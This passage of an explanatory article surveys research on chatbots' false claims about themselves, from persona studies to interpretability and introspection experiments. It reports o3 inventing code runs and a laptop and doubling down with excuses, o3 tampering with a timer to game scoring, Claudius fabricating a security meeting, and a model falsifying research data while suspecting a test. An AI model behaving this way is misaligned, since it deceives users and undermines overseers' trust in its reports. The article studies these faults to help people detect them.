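Rerunning a reply also helps distinguish between kinds of falsehood. A model with an outdated fact in its weights will tend to repeat the same wrong answer, whereas made-up details will vary. Calling those details lies would suggest that the model had compared them with a life of its own and chosen to say something false.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) gives post-training a larger part. In the first phase of training, a network learns to imitate all sorts of characters, many of them human. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to. The Assistant keeps human habits because it is built from imitations of humans. One of Anthropic's examples is a Claude model that told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.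 Anthropic leaves open how much of the system's behavior the persona explains.

According to the role-play account, the model answered as a parent because the Facebook thread called for one. According to the persona account, post-training had also not made the Assistant character stable enough to persist in that thread. The two accounts are compatible, and both are easy to fit to an incident after the fact. A better test would keep the questions the same and change only the character.

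### Where did the neurosurgeon train?

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, did roughly that with sixteen models whose weights anyone can download. The system prompt made the model a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner or a classical musician. In two control conditions, the prompt either described an AI assistant or was empty. Every conversation used the same four questions, starting with how the model had acquired its knowledge and ending with how it could know that its account of itself was right. Fifty conversations for each model and prompt produced 19,200 replies. Another language model judged whether each reply acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that it came from an AI.

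| System prompt | Replies that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| Empty | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

On the first question alone, the neurosurgeon persona acknowledged being an AI in 3.8% of replies. Averaged over the four professions, the rate ranged from 2.8% to 74.2% across models, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its rate.

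In some replies the model clearly invented a career, which goes further than failing to mention being an AI, but Diep did not count how many. In one conversation, Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. It later wrote that repetition and practice had changed its brain. It also listed the limits of its expertise at length, so a reader would have found its answers suitably modest.

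The 25 years in that biography came from the context window, because Diep's prompt described a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience at top medical centres. The model filled in the six-year residency, the sort of detail found in surgeons' accounts of their careers, much as Meta AI had filled in the teachers.

A second experiment, using only the neurosurgeon role, partly answers the objection that the models were just following instructions. Diep kept the role in place and added the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly". The rate at which the models acknowledged being AI rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%, although one might expect that wording to make the model more willing to step out of the role.

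The role-play account helps explain this last result, since an actor who has been told to act has more reason to stay in character. However, the added sentence had uneven effects. Twelve of the models improved by more than ten percentage points, but one got worse by eight. Diep also tried only one wording for each profession, and the financial advisor's prompt included less about a past career than the neurosurgeon's, so the gap between their results may have little to do with the professions themselves.

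Developers often assign such roles in the hope of better answers. A role such as world-class physicist gives the model a career to talk about, but Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing Pretend* that expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions.

### Taking the person out of the text

Readers who know they are talking to a chatbot can easily tell that its child is invented, but other claims are harder to catch. DeVrio and colleagues collected 395 chatbot outputs from 50 published sources, mostly news stories and social media posts from 2022 to 2024, and identified 19 types of expression in them that could make a system seem human. These include expressions of emotion, of relationships and of having a body. The Meta assistant's claim to have a child falls under having a body. The collection shows how varied such language is but not how common,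 because the researchers looked for outputs that somebody had already called humanlike or harmful.

In several cases users spotted an impossible claim at once. When one chatbot suggested brunch, the user asked how that would work with an AI. DeVrio and colleagues suggest that people may find claims more believable when they suit a machine, such as Bing Chat's statement that it had watched developers through their webcams. A chatbot saying "People often tell me" would be another example of a claim that suits a machine.

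In *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025), 350 people in the United States each read four chatbot replies, marked whatever seemed human and rewrote the text to seem less human. Two people read each of the 700 replies, and at least one of them found something humanlike in about 80% of the replies. Feelings or opinions were the most common reason, at 46%, and suggestions of physical action were the least common, at 18%. A claim to have a child is therefore an extreme example of something that readers notice in most chatbot text.

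The researchers sorted the rewrites into 28 types of edit. One removes any suggestion of a past that the system remembers, such as "my team used to be". Another adds a statement that the writer is an AI. One participant used it to change a claim to have been a young teenager from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been a young AI in those years, which sounds more candid but is just as false. When a chatbot said it had never seen a homeless person, another participant did better by replacing the remark with a statement that AI tools do not inhabit the physical world.

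Participants deleted "maybe" from some replies because doubt seemed human, but added it to others because the originals sounded too certain. The study collected these rewrites but didn't test their effect on readers, so it doesn't show which would give people a more accurate idea of the system. DeVrio and colleagues are sceptical of simple rules. They point out that even "I'm just a language model" can make a system seem more human, because it suggests that the system has examined itself.

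### Should a chatbot sound like a person?

Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues argue in *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (2023) that developers should leave out humanlike cues that serve no purpose, mainly because such cues can make people trust an answer more than its accuracy warrants. People respond to these cues automatically, even though they don't believe on reflection that a computer is a person. The researchers worry most about children, elderly or ill people, and those who are lonely. They also object to systems that present themselves as experts without having any qualifications, as Diep's neurosurgeon later did.

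They illustrate this by rewriting a chatbot's reply to someone who asks about the feeling of sun on the skin. In the original, the chatbot already denies having a body, but says, "I understand that many people enjoy" the sensation. Their version removes "I" and says that the data used to develop the model suggests that many people enjoy it. This wording is stiffer, but it describes more accurately where the statement comes from. The same edit would turn "people often tell me their second loaf comes out better," from the bread conversation, into a remark about what bakers have written.

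Abercrombie and colleagues recognise that there are reasons to make systems humanlike. Such systems hold users' attention and satisfy them more, which helps a product to spread, and some people hope that they will relieve loneliness. Many of the participants in Cheng and colleagues' study also found humanlike replies easier to deal with and more entertaining, though many worried that they could mislead. Abercrombie and colleagues also don't think the impression of a person can be removed entirely, because some people will see a person in anything that converses. How much this matters depends on the setting, and shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, does little harm.

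Other developers deliberately give their chatbots a human identity. Meta itself had AI accounts on its social networks that claimed a race and a gender, and deleted them in January 2025 after a backlash, according to Fortune (2025). One had told users that the engineers who created it did not match the identity it claimed. That statement may not be reliable either, because a model has no information about who built it unless that information is in its training data or context window.

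The most systematic attempt is AnthroDial, a Chinese framework for private messaging described in *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper criticises ordinary chatbots for over-explaining, sounding like assistants, repeating questions and drifting out of character. Its goal is text that could plausibly come from a particular person with a particular history, and it states that this implies nothing about consciousness or human identity. The software gives each character a biography, notes on the other speaker and a clock, so that the character can leave a message unanswered for a while or abandon a draft when interrupted.

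Their scoring rules are the opposite of the advice in *Mirages*. A conversation gets zero, however good the rest is, if the character mentions being an AI, contradicts its stated age or job, or claims to be sitting beside someone it is only texting. One way to earn credit is to answer "from life experience rather than fake authority", although the character's life experience is also fake.

By this standard, current models are not very good at imitating people. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of the 16 off-the-shelf systems compared, met every requirement in 32% of valid conversations. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task reached 39%. A language model judged the conversations, so the figures reflect one model's ratings of what is humanlike, and people might disagree. The training does show that developers can strengthen a model's claims to an invented life as well as suppress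 them.

A user who knowingly starts a conversation with a fictional friend has agreed to the fiction, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were less likely to object to a persona when the user had clearly asked for role-play. The parent in New York had instead asked to hear from other parents, so even someone who likes chatbots to have personalities would find the Meta comment hard to defend.

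A humanlike chatbot can do much of what people enjoy without claiming a false past. In the study by Gros and colleagues, participants thought a machine could truthfully say about 70% of the lines from small talk, and about 90% of those in which one speaker listened sympathetically to another. Meta's assistant could have sympathised with the parent, mentioned The Anderson School's programme and suggested asking the school to put them in touch with a family that had been through it.

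## OpenAI's o3 reports work on a laptop it never had

Meta's assistant withdrew its claim to have a child as soon as a parent challenged it. OpenAI's o3, a model that writes hidden reasoning before it replies, often defended its false claims instead. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a version of o3 shortly before its release in April 2025. The model described work it had not done, such as running a program, and added more detail when a user doubted it. It presented this work as the steps it had taken to reach its answer only a minute or so earlier.

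In ChatGPT, o3's statement "I ran this in Python" could be true. OpenAI released the model with tools, including web browsing and the programming language Python, and its system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's testing) explains that o3 uses them while it reasons. The version Transluce tested had no tools, so the statement was always false in that test.

### The lost prime number

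Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025) produced more than a thousand conversations for *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. A person wrote the user's messages in some, and a language model instructed to draw out the behaviour wrote them in others. The researchers then searched the transcripts with Docent, Transluce's own software, which uses another language model to read each conversation and pick out those that fit a description.

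In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its reply. In one, it specified a 2021 MacBook Pro. The search also found 352 cases in which o3 gave a detailed justification based on code it hadn't run. Many of the conversations were attempts to provoke the problem, so the counts show that it was easy to provoke but not how often an ordinary user would have run into it.

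In one exchange, a user asked o3 for a random prime number, and it gave a long one. When the user questioned the number, o3 claimed "overwhelming statistical evidence" that it was prime. That is a reasonable claim about a large prime, since the usual tests show that a number is extremely likely to be prime without proving it. Pressed further, o3 said it had used SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, and showed output with timings. o3 had not run any program, so it must have composed the output the way it composes any other text.

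The user then pointed out that the number was divisible by three. o3 blamed a typing error. It said that it had generated a prime, but a clipboard glitch had put the wrong number in the reply. It also said that the right number was gone because it had already closed the interpreter, the program that runs Python code.

You can check whether a number is divisible by three without a computer, by adding up its digits. A number written down without any calculation will very rarely be prime. Among 150-digit numbers, for example, only about one in 345 is. At each step o3 could have said that it had guessed, but instead it added an event that explained the latest problem, without withdrawing its earlier claims.

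### Where the invented work comes from

Part of the explanation, as with Meta's parent, is that o3 learned from text in which people report their own experience. Programmers asked how they got a number tend to say they ran a script, and they do paste the wrong thing and close windows too early. o3's excuses closely match theirs, which is good evidence that the excuses came from human writing. But every chatbot learns from such text, and Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models, including the older o1 and o3-mini, falsely claimed more often than its GPT models to have used a coding tool. Something else must account for that difference.

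That could be the way OpenAI trains its reasoning models. They go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scoring software can't tell whether a program ran, then "I checked this with SymPy" may score higher than "this is a guess", and the model will learn to write it.

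There is some evidence that o3 had learned to seek high scores, even by cheating. OpenAI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found o3 trying to cheat in roughly 1% of task attempts. In one task, making a piece of software run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for instance by replacing the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time. GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, is a more direct example. It sometimes used its web browser as a calculator but presented the result as though it had searched, and OpenAI traced this to a training fault that had rewarded superficial use of the browser.

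None of this shows that o3's training rewarded claims about invented laptops in particular. o3 also gave false information 33% of the time on questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and that it needed more research to understand why.

Transluce also suggested a cause involving the context window. At the time, OpenAI's software removed a model's hidden reasoning from the window after each reply, as Anthropic's does with older Claude models. So when the user asked how o3 knew that the number was prime, o3 no longer had the reasoning it had written while producing the number, whether that was an attempt at arithmetic or a guess. It had to compose an explanation without that reasoning, and the most likely explanation for knowing that a large number is prime involves a computer.

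OpenAI told developers that the hidden reasoning is removed. Its removal could explain why the two families of models differ, since the GPT models had no hidden reasoning to lose. But the reinforcement learning could explain the difference equally well, and comparing the families can't separate their effects. A better test would ask the same model the same questions with its reasoning left in place.

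Even without such a test, it's clear that removed reasoning can't fully explain the false claims. Some appear in the same reply that the reasoning led to, before the software has removed anything. Models also give wrong accounts of how they did a simple sum. And a model without a record could say so, as ChatGPT did when it told a Reddit user that it "wouldn't have a record" of writing an email. The missing reasoning explains why o3 couldn't give a true account of its work, but training probably does more to explain why it gave a false one and stuck to it.

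### Lying or improvising?

Users met the same behaviour after the release. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected their examples:

- A user looking for somewhere to get oatmeal learned that o3 had made several phone calls about a Blue Bottle café. It had spent eight seconds on the question.
- o3 told a reserve candidate for a Fulbright grant that about a third of reserves are promoted. When he asked for sources, it cited private chats and in-person question-and-answer sessions, among other things.
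- Peter Wildeford found a sentence in an email o3 had drafted for him, claiming that he had done something he had never done or even discussed. Here the invented past was the user's own.

Mowshowitz calls this lying, but he is glad the lies are so implausible, because they warn people of a problem that could be harder to spot in later models. Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether "lying" is the right word.

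One commenter had seen o3 claim to have spent "a weekend" or "an afternoon" on documents it had read in 36 seconds. The commenter found it odd to call this a lie, because nobody would believe it, the model had nothing to gain if somebody did (users prefer 36 seconds to a weekend), and a person given the same task might well say it truthfully. To the commenter, o3 seemed more like an actor improvising a human character and filling in details along the way. Another reader added that a model could still make such claims unless post-training specifically teaches it that the assistant doesn't spend weekends reading.

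The first commenter admitted that o3's claims about the laptop and the phone calls were harder to explain this way, because a user who believed them would trust the answer more. But these claims were no more believable than the one about the weekend, so the commenter suspected that o3 was somewhat confused about whether it was human.

A reader who disagreed was surprised that anyone still defended the model as confused. This reader argued that if training had rewarded o3 for satisfying a model that graded its work, o3 would produce exactly these claims, including the one about the weekend, because a grader might give credit for signs of effort. The reader also pointed to cases in which models planned a deception in their reasoning and then carried it out. One user reported that o3, stuck on a hard puzzle, had reasoned that it should fabricate an answer to satisfy him. The reader wrote that,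 whatever people call this behavior, it looks the same as lying from the outside and is the thing to worry about.

The reply was that a model can have knowledge without using it. A model asked to write a small child's thoughts may make them too sophisticated, then agree that they are when asked. Similarly, o3 might correctly answer a question about whether it can make phone calls, yet not draw on that knowledge while writing about a café. A later essay, *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, makes a similar distinction. Its author once absent-mindedly gave his weight as 240 instead of 140 at a government office, and doesn't think that was a lie, because a liar is aware of the truth and withholds it for a purpose.

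By that definition, whether an answer is a lie varies from case to case, and the best evidence is what the model wrote before it replied. The puzzle answer is a lie if the user reported the reasoning correctly. The weekend claim probably isn't. The published exchange about the prime number shows only what o3 told the user, so that answer may or may not be a lie. A user who relied on the number would be equally misled either way, but the difference matters to developers, because changing what a model takes itself to be won't help much if the fault lies in what the training rewards.

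### Claude signs a contract at the Simpsons' house

An experiment that Anthropic ran with the company Andon Labs in the same spring is good evidence for improvisation. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, managed a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claudius could search the web, set prices, message customers and ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

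On March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius replied indignantly and threatened to find another supplier. That night it also claimed to have signed its first contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

The next morning Claudius promised to deliver orders itself, wearing the blazer and tie that Anthropic later cited in its account of personas. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry snacks, Claudius responded with apparent alarm and tried to email the company's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never happened, at which it was supposedly told that someone had altered it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius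 gave the puzzled staff this explanation and went back to selling snacks.

It is hard to see what Claudius could have gained by claiming to have visited Evergreen Terrace, or why a calculating liar would pick that address. An in-person signing is something a human shopkeeper might mention in an argument with a supplier. Anthropic did not know what caused the episode, but noted that the setup was misleading in some respects, since it presented Claudius's messages as email when they went through the chat program Slack.

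*Should AIs have a right to their ancestral humanity?* describes a group chat in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 insisted over about a hundred messages that it was human, although people told it that it was an AI. It even began refusals with "as a human" instead of the usual "as an AI assistant". In another conversation on the same server, o3 called itself a "flesh-and-blood, coffee-powered, keyboard-tapping human".

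The security meeting also shows a risk of giving a model notes. o3 had no record of its work and made one up when asked, whereas Claudius had written a false event into the record it kept. A model that later reads such a note has no way to tell that the meeting never took place.

### How often newer models do it

o3 is no longer in use, and its successors misreport their work less often, though the decline has not been steady. OpenAI measures this in two ways, and neither gives the share of all ChatGPT replies that contain an invented action.

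One way to test for false reports is to set tasks likely to produce them. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave models a question that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to mention this. It also chose coding tasks likely to produce dishonest reports and counted false statements in the final message about completed actions, access to tools, checks, or work continuing in the background. OpenAI left out its products' standard instructions against such behaviour, so the failure rates should be higher than users would see.

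The other way starts from real conversations. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, deleted the last reply and had the new model write another. A language model then labelled the results under categories including "misrepresenting work completion". These conversations are much more typical than the tempting tasks, but the labels are less certain. OpenAI tested the method on a model it had already released, and the simulated rates of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI therefore compares one simulation with another, hoping the errors cancel out.

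| Models compared | What the test counts | Result for the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-5 (August 2025) | Deception in conversations typical of ChatGPT | Down from 4.8% to 2.1% of replies |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Misrepresenting finished work in simulated ChatGPT conversations | Down by about 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Misleading final reports on selected coding tasks | A quarter of the older model's rate |
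| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Not mentioning that search was unavailable | A tenth of the older model's rate |

The improvements in these rows can't be combined into one overall figure, because each test measures something different. Some models also got worse in particular ways. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work was its own when writing code inside the company. This is another invented past action, and a natural mistake for a model that can barely tell its own writing from anyone else's.

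Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated the false claim to a person or failed to correct it. Apollo warned against reading much into the low rate, partly because Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. It did this in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the low rate understates how often it would falsify data otherwise.

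Deception may also be getting harder to count. OpenAI now monitors the hidden reasoning of models in real use, which AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025) called the most consequential part of the GPT-5 release. This works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. Tests that compare a model's final message with what really happened depend less on its reasoning, so the results for coding and the missing search tool are probably more reliable.

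Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports the same kind of fault. On difficult tasks, the model sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed or returned something unexpected. A reader of the blog run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had similar trouble with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and asked how anyone could tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. Claims about actions, at least, can often be checked against a record of what the model did.

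### What the log can settle

When a chatbot uses a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format containing, for example, the code to run or the words to search for. Separate software carries out the request and returns the result. Many products show these steps, often in a panel the user has to open. If o3 had really tested its prime number, there would have been an entry with the code and another with the result. The output it showed was part of its reply, where a model can write anything, including invented timings.

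If a log that should list every tool call shows no run, the model's claim to have run something is false, however well the model defends it. A chatbot's claim to have made a phone call is likewise false if it has no telephone. Checking the log or the chatbot's tools is far better than asking the model again, which in o3's case led to the clipboard explanation.

A log entry proves only that something ran. OpenAI's monitoring caught GPT-5.6 Sol changing a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when it had done neither. The script assigned the expected answer instead of getting it from the integral, though a quick look at the files might have reassured a user because a script was there. The model found the problem itself after someone challenged it. To catch it, a user would have had to read the code, or change an input and see whether the answer changed.

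Citations also need checking. One LessWrong reader used o3 for short reviews of published figures and got numbers such as "14% market penetration", each with a link. The links led to real reports, but the first three the reader checked did not contain the numbers.

OpenAI advises people who use GPT-5.6 for coding to supervise its work, especially in long sessions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* doubts that this is much of a safeguard for users who don't know the basics of programming, and the logs of long sessions are also the most tedious to read. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to add a separate statement about any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. The training scores that statement only for honesty, so it doesn't penalize the model for admitting a shortcut. A confession is still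 a self-report, but it can help a user decide which part of the log to read first.

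## Claude explains how it added two numbers

A log can show whether o3 ran a program, but a model that does a sum without a tool leaves no log to check. The work happens in the network's internal numbers, and the user sees only the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this hidden work in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024.

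Researchers asked Claude for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to make 9. Schools teach addition this way, and each step is correct, but the researchers found a different method inside the network.

### Two paths to 95

The network estimated the total roughly and, in parallel, worked out the last digit exactly. On the rough path, it combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a total near 92. On the exact path, it used the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

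Tracing these paths is difficult because a single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, with 30 million units called features, to imitate much of what happens inside Claude. Only a few hundred features are typically active at once, and many respond to something a person can name. To learn what the addition features respond to, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. They then worked backwards from the answer to see which features contributed to it.

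The diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the team altered the corresponding activity in Claude. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as it should if a separate path supplies it, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Claude answered 91, not the 92 that the same logic predicts, so the account is incomplete.

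The feature for 6 + 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the publication year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Other language models also seem to add with a collection of rules of thumb instead of one general procedure, according to earlier work cited in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026). In that paper's tests, a small model trained on arithmetic failed when the numbers had more digits than those in its training data. A pupil who has learned to carry can add longer numbers, so the failure suggests that the model had not learned a general procedure, though it may also have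 had trouble representing the longer numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the tracing method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those, the method captures a small fraction of what the network does, and it doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. Altering the two paths changed the answer, which is good evidence that they exist, but there is weaker evidence that the model did nothing like carrying elsewhere, because the method could have missed it.

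### Learning to add and learning to explain

The model learned to add differently from how it learned to explain addition. Training adjusted its weights until its answers came out right, whatever internal method produced them. It learned to explain sums from text in which people describe carrying, and nothing required its explanations to match the method it used.

The remark about carrying is therefore probably a false claim of experience. Part of the reply is accurate, because the network did use 6 + 9. The reply is also a valid proof that 36 + 59 is 95, so someone who only wants to check the answer can go through the steps and ignore the claim that Claude followed them.

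Missing reasoning may partly explain o3's stories about its laptop, but it doesn't explain Claude's account of its addition. The sum and Claude's answer were both in its context when it was asked the second question, so traces of both paths were present in the network while it wrote about carrying. Claude apparently hadn't learned to turn those traces into a description.

A model can also write out its steps before it answers, and those steps may produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples. For the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that it would use the square root of 64, and it did. The other two problems involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. In one, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the tracing suggested that it had guessed.

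In the third example, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's steps changed to reach the new one. When they did the same with the square root problem, the model still got 8 for the square root of 64.

A reader could not tell from the written steps alone which of these calculations was real. But anyone can repeat the researchers' last test by starting a new chat and giving the chatbot the same problem with a different suggested answer, or with none.

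### When a name is familiar

Models also get questions they can't answer. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of such a sports figure. When they left out the labels that mark a chat and had it continue a sentence about him, it said he played pickleball.

In a chat, features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the default features and allow the model to answer "basketball". Batkin's name doesn't activate them, so the model still apologizes. The apology is slightly misleading because "cannot find" suggests that the model searched, and it hadn't.

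The researchers could get the model to make up an answer by artificially activating the known-answer features. It then said Batkin played a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing those features when the model was asked about Jordan sometimes made it reply with words like "Underspecified". However, activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be very strong. The researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

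The mechanism can also go wrong without any interference. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. His name had activated some of the features for known people and answers, though less strongly than Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model declined to answer. It also declined without any intervention when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study.

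The model appears to check whether a name is familiar separately from retrieving facts about the person. It is therefore most likely to make up an answer when a name is familiar enough to override its default of declining but it never learned the details well, as with a city's mayor or the lesser works of a known scholar. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites research showing a related mistake in people, who can believe they have memorised something merely because it is familiar.

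### Planting a concept

So the self-report "I don't know" has some connection to what happens inside the network. Other self-reports may be right without one. For example, a chatbot that calls itself a language model is correct, but it learned to say so in training and hasn't inspected anything.

Jack Lindsey, who had also worked on the addition study, designed a stricter test for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in October 2025. He recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activity for many other words, which left roughly the model's pattern for bread. He then told the model that he might plant a thought in it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything and what the thought was about. The text the model read gave no clue to either answer.

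With the pattern added at the best depth and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no pattern added, none of the released Claude models tested gave a false alarm. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own reply. Adding the same patterns during unrelated questions didn't make the model answer yes more often.

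A success rate of 20% is low, but it would be hard to reach by guessing, because the model had to name a specific word and raised no false alarms. Even when it names the right word, the rest of its reply may be invented. After Lindsey planted a pattern taken from text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly connected it with shouting, but it also called the thought "overly intense", which nothing in the experiment can confirm. The wording of the question also mattered. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the planted concept.

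In another experiment, Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, inserted an unrelated word such as "bread" as its reply, and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had planted the pattern for bread before the inserted reply, the model was more likely to say the word was intentional, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

This suggests that when Claude judges whether a line is its own, it relies partly on predictions the network had already made when the line appeared. So the judgement has a real basis, though the reason Claude gives for it may not.

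### What does a model notice?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) repeated the planting test on models whose weights anyone can download. The table gives results for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

| Version of the model | Reported a planted thought when there was one | Reported one when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | About 40% | 42.3% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
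| After post-training, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Before post-training, the model said yes about as often whether or not the researchers had planted anything, so its 40% isn't evidence that it noticed anything. After post-training, it said yes much less often, and only when they had planted something. For the last row, the researchers removed an internal signal that makes the model refuse requests, because they suspected that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. Even then, the model noticed and correctly named the planted concept in only 24.1% of trials.

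In Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, Lindsey said the ability "emerged without training", presumably meaning that nobody had trained the models for this task. Ordinary post-training does seem to produce it. Macar and colleagues tested a second model at each stage of its training and found that the ability appeared when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse replies. They also found that the post-trained Gemma's default answer is no, and that a planted concept suppresses this default, much as a familiar name suppresses "can't answer".

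*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the planted concept. They then tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". So a model that reports a planted thought about apples may be right that a thought was planted but wrong that it was about apples.

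Singh and colleagues doubt that models notice their internal states at all. In Lindsey's test, "someone altered my internal activity" and "something is odd here" are true in exactly the same trials, so the researchers added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic but left its internal activity unchanged. Two open models that had done well on the original test, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, often reported a planted thought in these trials too. When the researchers also let them answer that the text was responsible, neither could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

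Singh and colleagues compare this with a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too high. The program would often be right, but few people would say it was examining itself. They conclude that the test doesn't show that models can introspect, though they don't rule it out. They couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey had used, because Anthropic doesn't give outsiders access to the models' internal activity.

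In a later test, models had to give a more specific report. For *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) listed ten words or parts of words in the prompt and planted a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to say which, and the researchers scored only the first token of its answer. Three fairly small models averaged between 44% and 66% across six ways of labelling the positions, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten positions.

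These figures make the models look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers kept only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. With one set of labels, Llama 3.1 8B also raised a false alarm in 87% of the trials with nothing planted. But there is good evidence that the reports depended on the network's internal state. When the researchers made one or two components of the network draw on a different position, that position became the most common answer.

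Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection if the report depends on it, while Singh and colleagues want evidence that the network represents its own states as such. Chatbot users don't need to settle this disagreement. By either standard, the experiments show that a model can sometimes report a simple fact about its internal state, but none shows that it can describe how it reached an answer.

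Users usually ask about an answer after receiving it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) comes closer to that situation by planting the concept during an earlier message, and reports that models can detect this too. Detecting a planted concept is still much easier than reconstructing a calculation.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper, may explain why a model can report some things and not others. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues measured which concepts inside a model tend to influence what it later writes. As Bownds (2026) summarises it in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, they argue that these concepts form a privileged set that the model can report and reason with, while most of its processing stays automatic and inaccessible. The two paths to 95 may be part of that inaccessible processing, but this is a guess.

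### "How do you know that?"

Suppose a chatbot recommends an overnight rise for bread dough, and the user asks how it knows. It might reply, "Yeast works slowly in the cold, and you said your kitchen is cold. I learned this from baking books. I compared several rising times before choosing overnight, though I'm less sure about rye."

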